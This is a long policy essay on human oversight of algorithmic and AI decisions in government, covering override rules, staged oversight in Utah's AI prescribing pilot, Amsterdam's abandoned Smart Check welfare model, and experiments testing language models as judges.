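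### An official must explain a rejection but not an acceptance

In 2024 the campaign group Privacy International published documents about a Home Office tool called IPIC, which recommends immigration cases for officials to act on. It reported that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but not if they accepted one. The Home Office says that a human remains responsible for each decision.

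There is a reasonable case for asking officials to explain their overrides. They sometimes replace a system's result without a reason they could defend, as the Monday overrides at the homelessness service suggest. Requiring a written explanation discourages overrides made on a whim and gives managers a record they can use to learn where the system keeps going wrong.

But the rule makes rejecting a proposal slower and riskier than accepting it. If Joan's caseworker needs six minutes to write an explanation, rejecting a proposal takes him ten minutes and accepting it takes four. He can also get into trouble for a badly argued rejection, whereas nobody will read his reasons for an acceptance. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after an override, and who doubt that they can justify it well, may let the system's output stand.

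An agency could ask officials for reasons whether they accept or reject the AI's recommendation, but they would probably soon use a stock sentence for acceptances. It might be better to require a short note on every rejection and on a random tenth of acceptances, and to give staff time to write both. Officials would then know that someone might ask them why they agreed.

### Oversight loosens in stages

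A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages of physician oversight in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

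If AI takes on authority in stages, the state doesn't have to trust an untried system with everything on the first day, or pay doctors forever to approve prescriptions that are nearly always right.

They can also make people confident too early. An AI that chose the wrong treatment for 3% of patients would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes in the first 100, because 0.97 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.05. An AI with a 0.6% error rate would have the same chance of making no mistakes in the first 500. That error rate may be acceptable for acne cream, but in a benefits agency that handles a million claims a year, it would mean 6,000 wrong decisions.

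The calculation assumes that the reviewing doctors notice every mistake and later patients resemble the early ones. Neither is certain, and a software update could make the early record irrelevant. Reviews after the fact also come too late for the patient concerned. If Joan's agency copied the Utah plan, a reviewer in the second stage might find the laundry error only after her rent was due. The agency could allow for these problems by loosening its oversight of approvals well before that of refusals, and returning to full review after each major update.

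### Oversight as a job

Whichever arrangement an agency picks, someone has to spend the day overseeing the AI. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) therefore treat oversight as a question of work design, the branch of psychology that studies how tasks and responsibilities affect the people who carry them out.

In workshops, four groups of three people who knew either computer science or psychology were asked to check how an AI had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many participants tried to check them all and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about approaches that used their judgment, such as concentrating on borderline grades or looking for the mistakes that this AI was prone to make.

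The participants wanted to know exactly what their task and responsibilities were, and to have some insight into how the AI graded. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful and exchange views with other overseers. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with SMART, an existing model of good work, to produce twelve considerations for people who design overseers' screens. In SMART, good work is stimulating, lets people master skills, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

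Joan's caseworker has a job that fails on nearly all of these. He never hears what became of the claims he questioned, so he can't get better at questioning them. An agency could tell him each month which of his decisions a reviewer later changed, and let him compare difficult cases with colleagues. It is unclear whether that would lead him to catch more errors, because the workshops identified what a few people wanted from the job but did not test whether a redesigned job produces better decisions.

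Some regulators of dangerous machinery already require this kind of design. Crootof and colleagues describe US railway rules that require the designers of automatic train controls to give operators enough warning before they have to act, and to tell them why the system did what it did. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance in a form they can later compare with what happens in service. A benefits agency could do the same with little effort. It would have to write down an assumption, such as "a caseworker will notice a wrong income figure within four minutes", and then check whether it is true. Crootof and colleagues accept that regulation this demanding may be harder to justify where failures don't kill people.

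### Writing oversight into the contract

Suppliers have often decided what officials can see and change before the software arrives. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) want public bodies to settle these things earlier, when they buy the system. The contract would specify where a person must confirm a result, how staff can override or suspend the system, where staff should send doubtful cases and which officials hold which controls. One suggested clause would let a human operator override any AI recommendation and require the system to log both the recommendation and the final decision.

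The buyer would then test these requirements before accepting the software, using realistic cases and the kind of staff who will work with it. Abbasi and colleagues warn that an override can exist and still be unusable because the screen is badly laid out or staff have too little time. In a test for Joan's agency, a caseworker would get four minutes to correct a made-up claim that lists an old employer. The caseworker would discover the locked income field at once, while the agency could still refuse to pay for the system.

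Their sample clause would not be enough by itself. A supplier could satisfy it with a button that overrides today's refusal but leaves the laundry wages in the file, where they could cause another refusal next year. A contract also binds the supplier, but the agency sets the caseworker's targets and decides what happens to him when he disagrees. Abbasi and colleagues leave it to later research to test whether the proposal works. Even so, procurement looks like a good place to start, because an agency has more influence over a supplier before it signs the contract than afterwards.

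### Better roles for a system that should not exist

Critics of this approach fear that a well-described human role makes a bad system look respectable. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They quote Ben Green's argument that oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". If an agency can answer every complaint about its fraud score by pointing to the official who checks it, the agency has less reason to fix or abandon the score.

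People who want better roles can reply that a human role makes a system seem legitimate mostly because the role is vague. Wilson and colleagues themselves ask who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any effect, and a role designer would ask the same questions. An agency that answered them honestly about Joan's caseworker would have to admit that he cannot change the result, and would find it hard to keep presenting him as a safeguard.

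Crootof and colleagues go further and accept that putting a person in the loop is sometimes not worthwhile. Audits of the system, or a right for people to contest its decisions, may achieve more. They also discuss police use of facial recognition, where an officer who checks each match might prevent some false arrests. But the check would do nothing about the heavy surveillance of Black communities or the power that the technology gives the police, and Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that adding it could amount to "ethics washing".

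The reply therefore answers complaints about sham oversight well, but it is much weaker when people object to the system's purpose. A reviewer who meets all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions can reject a false match or a mistaken fraud score, but she cannot decide that the agency should stop scanning faces or scoring claimants. Much more senior people need to make that decision before anyone writes her job description.

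## The view that agencies must justify a system before anyone oversees it

An agency usually decides to score claimants with an algorithm before it defines the role of the person who will oversee the scores, and it seldom has to defend that decision in public. Some critics want the agency to prove publicly, before it uses a system on any claim, that the system suits the decision and that staff can supervise it. Green (2022) makes the fullest case for this order in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

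### Three kinds of oversight in 41 policies

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents that set out how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, and eight were policy guidance. The other ten dealt with American risk scores for criminal defendants and with the Allegheny model for child abuse and neglect. He sorted all 41 by the kind of oversight they required.

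| Requirement | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A decision must not be "solely" automated | 20 | The EU's general data protection law |
| Officials must keep their discretion | 14 | Allegheny County's assurance that supervisors decide which reports to look into |
| Human input must be "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Green first objects that people cannot do what these documents expect of them. A limit on solely automated decisions doesn't cover the decision to refuse Joan, because her caseworker signs it, even if he does nothing else. Twelve of the laws also let people ask for a human review, but Joan would have to know about that right and could use it only after the agency had refused her.

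Giving officials discretion goes further, but Green interprets the experiments as showing that people are bad at judging which results to override. American judges, for instance, regularly depart from risk scores, often to detain people whose scores favored release. He mentions one contrary study, in which staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the model's errors.

None of the seven documents that call for meaningful input defines the term. Green infers that they seem to want officials who can disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. He replies that officials in most high-stakes settings can already disagree, that explanations can make them trust wrong results more, and that they keep deferring to systems even after training.

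### How an overseer can shield a bad system

Green's second objection is that promising oversight that doesn't work can do harm, because it reassures people who would otherwise have objected. His best example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence has no use. If it is supposed to improve sentences, it must change some of them, so the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do that. By the same reasoning, he argues that if officials trust a system only on condition that somebody overrides it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

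Oversight also gives vendors and agency leaders someone they can blame when a system fails. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who told a television programme that the failure was "a horrible investigation". The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the officers partly responsible, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to give officers such a tool.

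His evidence for this second objection is weaker than for the first. The survey shows what 41 documents contain, and a few cases show officials hiding behind human oversight. Neither shows how many agencies would have dropped a bad system if they could not have pointed to a person checking it.

### Two stages before adoption

Green would replace the blanket requirement for a human overseer with what he calls institutional oversight, at least for high-stakes decisions. In the first stage, the agency would write a report justifying the system. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate they became. For other uses, the agency would have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which means publishing its code, training data and test results. The agency may largely automate decisions that need little discretion if the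 algorithm has passed strict tests. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In intermediate cases, people should keep deciding alone unless studies show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The report must also show that the proposed human oversight works. Developers would first watch members of the public use the system in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then repeat the test with the officials who would use it. After adoption, the agency would keep recording overrides to see whether staff treat some groups worse than others. None of the policies in Green's survey required testing people and the algorithm together before the system was put into use.

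In the second stage the public, or a body that answers to it, reviews the report and approves or rejects it. One of Green's two models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have had to publish a report and win a city council vote before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies he suggests "notice and comment", the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and answers them in its final version. The council vote is the stronger check because the council can refuse, whereas a federal agency that has answered its critics can usually go ahead, subject to court review.

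### A fraud score on trial

Suppose Joan's agency wants to buy a tool that gives every new claim a fraud score. Caseworkers would see the score and choose which claims to send to investigators. Fraud depends on what a claimant knew and intended, so a score could at most help select claims for a closer look.

The agency takes 400 old claims that investigators have checked thoroughly, 40 of which were fraudulent. It should have picked them at random, because the claims that officials once found suspicious would make a misleading sample. The (invented) results look like this:

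| Who selects the claims | Sent to investigators | Fraudulent | Honest | Fraud missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the score | 80 | 24 | 56 | 16 |
| The score alone | 60 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Caseworkers with the score | 90 | 28 | 62 | 12 |

The score gets excellent results when used alone, and the supplier would advertise them. But the agency plans to have caseworkers use the score, and it would then investigate six more honest people than it does now. If it had committed beforehand to not increasing that number, it could not adopt the tool based on these figures. The difference of six might be chance, but the agency has the burden of proof, so an unclear result counts against the tool. The agency could run a larger trial, or propose that the score select claims by itself, which would need a new justification.

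The agency should also test the safeguard it plans to rely on. It could add 20 honest claims to those the caseworkers review, each with a high score and an out-of-date record like Joan's laundry wages. If the agency's report names the caseworkers as the protection against such errors, they should clear nearly all 20 in the four minutes they normally get for each claim. If they clear only five, the agency has to find another protection or give up the tool.

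Green doesn't set any of these pass marks, and no statistician could, because somebody has to decide how many honest people the agency may investigate for each fraud it catches. That is a good reason to have the second stage.

### Predictions that should not drive decisions

Green would let agencies use a well-tested algorithm. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) are more suspicious of one kind of system, which they call predictive optimization. In these systems, machine learning predicts a future outcome for an individual, and somebody uses the prediction to make a decision about that individual. Joan's housing benefit rule doesn't qualify, because people wrote it and it predicts nothing. The model that refused her a hardship loan would qualify if developers had trained it on data about past borrowers to predict who repays.

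Wang and colleagues went through 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight of the most consequential. They identified seven flaws that they think developers cannot fix through engineering.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may lead to a bad decision | Courts set higher bail for risky defendants, which can itself make reoffending more likely |
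| The model predicts a stand-in for what matters | A US health tool predicted the cost of patients' care rather than their need for it |
| The training data don't match the cases | Some courts used a risk tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice |
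| Errors fall unevenly on different groups | If groups have different re-arrest rates, a score that means the same for each will raise false alarms at different rates |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | Staff have to explain the model, show people their data and review contested cases |
| People adapt to the score | A proposed formula for allocating kidneys would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their own |

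They conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate unless developers show how a system avoids each flaw. They do not object to a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday, but they require stronger justification when a decision is severe, when it imposes a burden and when people cannot go elsewhere. Public decisions often meet all three conditions. They suggest replacing prediction with simple categories that policymakers debate openly, or with a partial lottery. The hardship fund, for example, could draw lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

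The flaw about decisions is the most damaging because greater accuracy doesn't fix it. Joan may be likely to miss repayments because she lacks the money the loan would give her, and a model that only predicts repayment doesn't show whether lending would help. All four authors also contributed to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), who argue that systems built to solve prediction problems act as policy interventions once an agency uses them.

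The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors argue that some decisions need only a prediction. You take an umbrella if you expect rain, and taking it doesn't change the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem like that. Fraud checks on existing claims come fairly close, because Joan's claim is either right or wrong when it arrives, and investigating it won't change that. Strictly speaking, a fraud score doesn't predict the future, so it falls outside Wang and colleagues' definition, although several of the seven flaws still apply to it.

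The eight case studies don't prove that every such system fails, because Wang and colleagues chose them for their impact and much of the evidence is partial. For a life insurance tool, the evidence was partial or circumstantial on all seven flaws, partly because companies disclose so little. The evidence justifies asking developers for proof, but it isn't strong enough to predict what that proof would show.

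### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a system for screening welfare applications and then gave it up. Caseworkers reviewed every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people at home. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to do the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people while finding more of the faulty applications.

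Amsterdam's designers picked a model that people can interpret, trained it on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age. An application with a risk score above 0.56 went to the enforcement department, where one employee checked whether it deserved investigation and another investigated it. A third, from a different department, made the decision. Staff had training and instructions on avoiding automation bias. Amsterdam had therefore already done much of what advocates of better understanding or better roles recommend.

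The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, and that it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Dutch applicants fared worse on another measure of fairness, since 39.6% of the flags on them were wrong, compared with 33.3% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that it would wrongly investigate. It reweighted the training cases, and the gap by nationality almost disappeared.

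In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem. Lighthouse Reports suspects the 0.56 cut-off was too low, because over half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city could have raised the cut-off, but that would not have explained why the bias had reversed.

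The city's own account is more favourable. Its project page on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no comparison on the same applications. In both accounts, however, the city could not rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, considered that reason enough to stop the project in November 2023. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

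Rotterdam used a fraud model on welfare recipients without first justifying it. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. It dropped the model in 2023 after journalists exposed the bias. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified such biases before using the model by examining the categories built into it.

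Amsterdam's test is good evidence for Green's first stage, but that stage should permit a small live trial. After the designers adjusted the model, the trial on old applications looked reassuring, and only the live pilot revealed the failure. Laboratory tests would probably have missed it too. The agency should fix the live trial's stopping rule in advance, and full use should require a separate decision.

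### Delay, and the people who did the work before

Testing delays useful systems, and people may suffer in the meantime. Amsterdam predicted that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents a year out of debt collection. Each year of testing would have meant losing those benefits if the forecast was right, but the pilot gave little sign that it was. Delay does harm only if the system works, and the agency doesn't know that until it has run the test. Green also limits his procedure to high-stakes uses, so a tool like a spelling checker wouldn't need a council vote.

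A harder objection is that Green's scheme makes people the default whenever the evidence for an algorithm is weak, without requiring anyone to justify relying on people instead. When Amsterdam's system failed its test, the city went back to its caseworkers, though its own analysis had shown that they too were biased, against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process".

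There is some reason to hold a new system to a higher standard than current practice, because a model applies the same mistake to everyone at once and an agency that has just paid for it will be reluctant to switch it off. That doesn't excuse ignoring a known bias in current practice. The agency should test that practice too, as Amsterdam did, and publish a plan to improve it if the new system fails. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

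### Who speaks for the public

Public review can fail because the wrong people dominate it. A supplier can pay somebody to write comments while Joan is at work cleaning hotel rooms. A majority of voters may also be happy with a harsh system for people on benefits. Green himself calls public participation in these decisions an open challenge.

Amsterdam did hear from claimants through its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop the project because it thought profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some of the variables the Participation Council disliked, including age, and continued. The elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Paul de Koning, who managed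 the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group. The city has since abolished the Participation Council.

A binding vote would have forced the city to answer the claimants' objection as well as their list of variables. It might also have ended a project that taught the city something about its own caseworkers. That knowledge was worth having, but the city could have gained it by testing only the caseworkers. Publication helps even where the vote is weak or one-sided. Lighthouse Reports could check Amsterdam's claims because the city released the model and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

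### When an assessment becomes paperwork

An agency that has to justify a system in writing may do so only as a formality, or not at all. Australia's national audit office, the ANAO, reported in 2025 that 74% of the AI models in use at the country's tax office had no completed data ethics assessment as of August 2024. The tax office accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations.

The White House budget office, OMB, directed US federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. The safeguards include an impact assessment and testing before use. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put them in place or stop using the system. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. Some had finished, including the Labor Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Others still had work to do, and a few seemed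 to have missed the deadline.

Some agencies took the high-impact label off a system instead. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a website built from the government's own list, shows 445 high-impact systems and another 110 that agencies first presumed to be high-impact but later declared were not. Many of those decisions may be correct, but an agency that can exempt itself by changing a label has an incentive to do so. Someone outside the agency should therefore check the label.

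Even a completed assessment can become outdated. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Amsterdam's Smart Check still includes claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff do. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it abandoned the system. The entry does list the system's status as "out of use".

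Green would reply that nobody has the power to block a system on the basis of these assessments. Under his scheme, an agency could not switch on a system before finishing its report, and people outside the agency would judge the report. That would deal with missing assessments better than with empty ones, because a council can approve a badly written report as easily as an official can sign a bad refusal. The scheme also depends on politicians wanting to ask whether a system should be used. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch complain that too many state leaders decide how to use AI before deciding whether to use it at all.

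## The view that machines should decide more cases themselves

People who want machines to decide more cases think Amsterdam's return to its biased caseworkers was typical. In their view, critics study a new system closely and hardly look at the officials it would replace. *A Right to a Human Decision*, by the law professor Aziz Huq (2020), describes a machine-learning tool in Flint, Michigan, that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city let people choose the pipes again, and they found defective ones far less often.

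Supporters of this view want machines to decide routine cases, while people set the rules, audit the results and hear appeals. This could give difficult cases more human attention than they get now. Suppose Joan's agency receives a million claims a year. At four minutes per claim, it needs about 38 caseworkers. To spend 40 minutes on each, long enough to ring the claimant and look at a payslip, it would need about 380. But if software approved the 800,000 simplest claims, 76 caseworkers could give 40 minutes to each of the remaining 200,000.

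Mistakes may also be easier to correct when software makes them. If one caseworker misreads payslips, his manager has to notice and retrain him, and a colleague may be misreading them in some other way. If software counts old employers as current ones, the agency can change a single instruction, run the past year's claims again and pay everyone it wrongly refused.

### Decisions that depend on the judge

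Americans who are denied disability benefits can appeal to an administrative law judge. In *Social Security Disability* (2017), GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. The estimate adjusted for many differences between claimants and hearing offices. GAO found that the variation narrowed by only five points between 2007 and 2015.

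Asylum decisions vary even more. Immigration judges' grant rates over six years ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). These rates don't adjust for differences in the nationalities of each judge's applicants or in how many had lawyers. But large gaps remained when GAO controlled for such differences in 2008. For one of the two main kinds of application, the most generous judge was at least four times as likely to grant asylum as the least generous in 14 of the 19 courts it studied.

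Gaps this large mean that many people win or lose by luck. They don't show which judges are right, and judges can become more consistent without becoming fairer. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, a rate that leaves little room for judges to differ.

### Language models in the judge's place

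In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge by giving it an appeal against a war crimes conviction. In earlier experiments, 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided the same appeal. Versions of the case varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the precedent favoured upholding or reversing the conviction. When the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent favoured upholding, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs. In the same situation, 91% of the students upheld it, but only 40% of the judges did.

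*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes a second experiment, which tested GPT-5 on a case about a routine car accident. A court had valued the injured passenger's pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the award depended on which state's law applied. Some of the 61 federal judges in the original study had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others had a looser standard and applied the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took that to be the state where both people lived.

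The judges followed the law, as the designers defined it, 52% of the time. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs. Many judges seem to have disliked the cap, since 31% applied it when 46% should have. Even the fixed rule didn't always hold them: where it capped the award of a sympathetic plaintiff, only about a third obeyed it. (With 61 judges spread over eight versions of the case, that figure rests on a handful of people.)

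The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, who had 50 minutes and no clerks. The 200 runs also all came from GPT-5, so they show how consistent it is on this case but little about other cases. An agency would have to choose its model carefully, since Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100% but Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%. GPT-4.1 always picked the state where both people lived, which was correct under the standard but not under the rule.

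Benefits work often depends on vaguer questions. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, took their questions from Poland's disability boards. They gave 35 doctors and psychologists, and seven models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, invented descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD. Each expert or model rated how well the person functioned, then decided whether the person needed constant or long-term help. The ratings had no significant association with the decisions in either group, although one would expect people with worse ratings to get more help.

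The models were therefore no better than the experts in this respect. Like the doctors, they granted help less often than the psychologists did. They also tended to interpret "basic life needs" as survival and self-care, leaving out communication and social life. A weaker model might also give inconsistent answers. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), two small models ranked people by vulnerability, and some of the rankings had almost nothing in common from one run to the next.

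### A right to a well-calibrated decision

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. Huq argues that four possible reasons for a general right to a human decision are inadequate.

The first argument for adding a person is accuracy. Huq doubts that this reduces errors overall, which is a question for experiments on human overrides. The second argument is that people can supply facts the machine lacks. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she went without federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that people who appeal do not always have good cases. In a later essay for Psyche, he imagines wealthy parents challenging low grades that their children deserved. If fallible reviewers raise some of those grades,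 the appeals add errors. He also argues that where the law specifies in advance which facts matter, a claimant's further reasons can rarely change the result.

That last argument fails for Joan because her income is one of the relevant facts and the agency has the wrong figure for it. Huq would rather fix the data for everyone than correct one case at a time, but the agency may not find out that the laundry record is wrong until Joan tells someone.

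The third reason is that the state owes people explanations and individual treatment. Huq points out that officials often don't explain their decisions, and that a machine's designers choose its grounds for deciding in advance. The fourth is that machines give the state too much power over its citizens. Huq shares some of this worry but doubts that individuals could do much about it by separately asking for a human. He would keep machines out of decisions that need ethical judgment or lack good data. He considers high-volume welfare decisions suitable for machines.

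In place of a right to a human decision, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Suppose a model estimates how likely each claim is to be valid, and Joan's agency has officials investigate 1,000 claims thoroughly to check it. The invented results are:

| Model's estimate that the claim is valid | Claims | Valid claims | Share valid |
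|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |

This model is perfectly calibrated, but a model that gives every claim an 80% chance of being valid is too, because 800 of the 1,000 claims are valid. That second model gives valid and invalid claims the same score, so the agency can't use it to distinguish them. The agency needs a model that is calibrated and also separates valid claims from invalid ones well.

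An average can also hide errors for particular groups. Suppose 100 of the 300 claims in the middle row come from people who recently changed jobs, and 90 of those are valid. Of the other 200, only 120 are valid. The row still averages 70%, but the model's scores are much too low for people like Joan. Even if a model is calibrated for every group, somebody has to choose the cut-off. If the agency refuses every claim in the bottom row, it will refuse 20 people who should have been paid.

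Huq's right covers more than this statistical property, because he wants it to include due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises it as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. The right is useful to a claimants' organisation that can get the agency's test results, but less useful to Joan. In the Psyche essay, Huq accepts that it is mainly a claim to be judged by a good instrument, and even a good instrument gets some cases wrong. Joan could lose her rent money because of a well-calibrated system's mistake and have no grounds for complaint under this right.

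### Whether American law leaves room

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that US administrative law could accommodate machine learning without much change. Congress may delegate power to an agency if it gives the agency a guiding principle, and they thought algorithms fit this rule well because designers have to state the goal precisely. The Constitution also requires due process, but courts decide how much procedure to require by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the government's costs. The Supreme Court set out that test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), when it let the government stop a man's disability benefits without a prior hearing. Under this test, the case for a hearing is weaker if an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than officials do.

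Coglianese and Lehr also considered discrimination and transparency. Constitutional discrimination claims usually require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an algorithm produces the disparity. They thought an agency could often satisfy a court's demand for reasons by disclosing the algorithm's goal, data and test results.

Their argument fits a purpose-built model better than a language model. When an agency adapts a general-purpose system, nobody has written down the agency's goal in mathematical form, so the point about delegation is somewhat weaker. The ruling that a hearing can wait also depends on a proper hearing taking place later.

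Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, wants to change the law to suit AI. He uses "settlement" to mean a lasting bargain in which agencies take on more complicated work and outsiders get some way to check it. He dates the first to the railroads, the second to the Depression and the third to the complex science of the late twentieth century. Each time, judges who could not follow the substance checked the procedure instead, and procedural requirements grew. Revising one limit on air pollution recently took three years and involved 700,000 comments. Caputo hopes AI can make complicated decisions easier for courts and citizens to understand, so that they can check the substance again.

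He divides decisions into three types. He is most willing to use AI in high-volume cases with little discretion, such as benefits and permits, where it can match facts to criteria, flag unusual cases and explain each result. For technical rules such as air quality standards, he wants it to summarise evidence and help experts. The third type is choices between values, such as privacy against security, or how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions. He thinks AI may set out the options and who would gain or lose, but should not make these choices.

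His reason is that a system can hide the choice by appearing to calculate the answer. He calls this "values laundering". Suppose an agency asks a model for the "optimal" number of fraud investigations. The answer depends on how much recovered money would justify investigating an honest person. If the agency publishes only the number, voters will see a technical finding and have nobody to argue with about that trade-off.

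Caputo would also require agencies to keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and to start a new procedure whenever an update in effect changes the rule. Courts would defer to agencies that audit their systems properly.

The weak point is the boundary between his types. He gives disability benefits as an example of a decision with little discretion, but GAO's 46-point gap suggests otherwise, and Social Security Administration officials attributed the gap partly to judicial discretion. In the Polish study, the result could depend on whether being able to talk to other people is a basic need, so even an ordinary benefit claim can involve a choice between values. An agency should look for terms like "basic need" before it hands a class of cases to machines, and have people decide publicly what those terms mean.

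### Real authority and job titles

Caputo notes that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory. That figure is a poor measure of authority, since it counts a tool that summarises letters the same as one that refuses claims. A better test is whether a system's result takes effect without any human action. By that test, machines have had authority for decades, for example in Dutch child benefit, but they have mostly applied rules written by people to narrow questions.

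Utah's acne pilot goes further, because after the first 100 patients the AI's prescriptions take effect before a doctor reviews them. But the state is permitting a company to make a medical decision, which is different from letting AI decide who gets a state benefit. Agents that work through a public decision over many steps would go further still, but Rystrøm and colleagues' review showed that researchers have hardly studied them in use.

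Albania's AI "minister" shows that a system's title is a poor guide to its authority. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's services website, as the minister for public procurement. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running it. Diella would have real authority if it could award a contract without an official's approval, but the title doesn't show whether it can. A program with no title that can stop someone's payments on its own has more power than a minister who can only recommend.

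### The same mistake in every case

A careless official harms only the people whose cases he handles, but a faulty system can harm everyone it deals with, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did. GPT-4.1's performance in the car accident case shows how consistency can make things worse. It got none of the Wyoming cases right, whereas judges who disagreed with one another would have got some right.

Supporters reply that the total number of wrongful refusals matters more. If officials wrongly refuse 3% of a million claims, they turn away 30,000 people, while a system that wrongly refuses 1% would turn away 10,000. Supporters add that a uniform mistake is easier to find, since one well-chosen test case would have exposed GPT-4.1's. This is a good reply as long as somebody runs the test. It is less comforting if all 10,000 are people who recently changed jobs, because then one group suffers all the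 wrongful refusals while everybody else gets better service.

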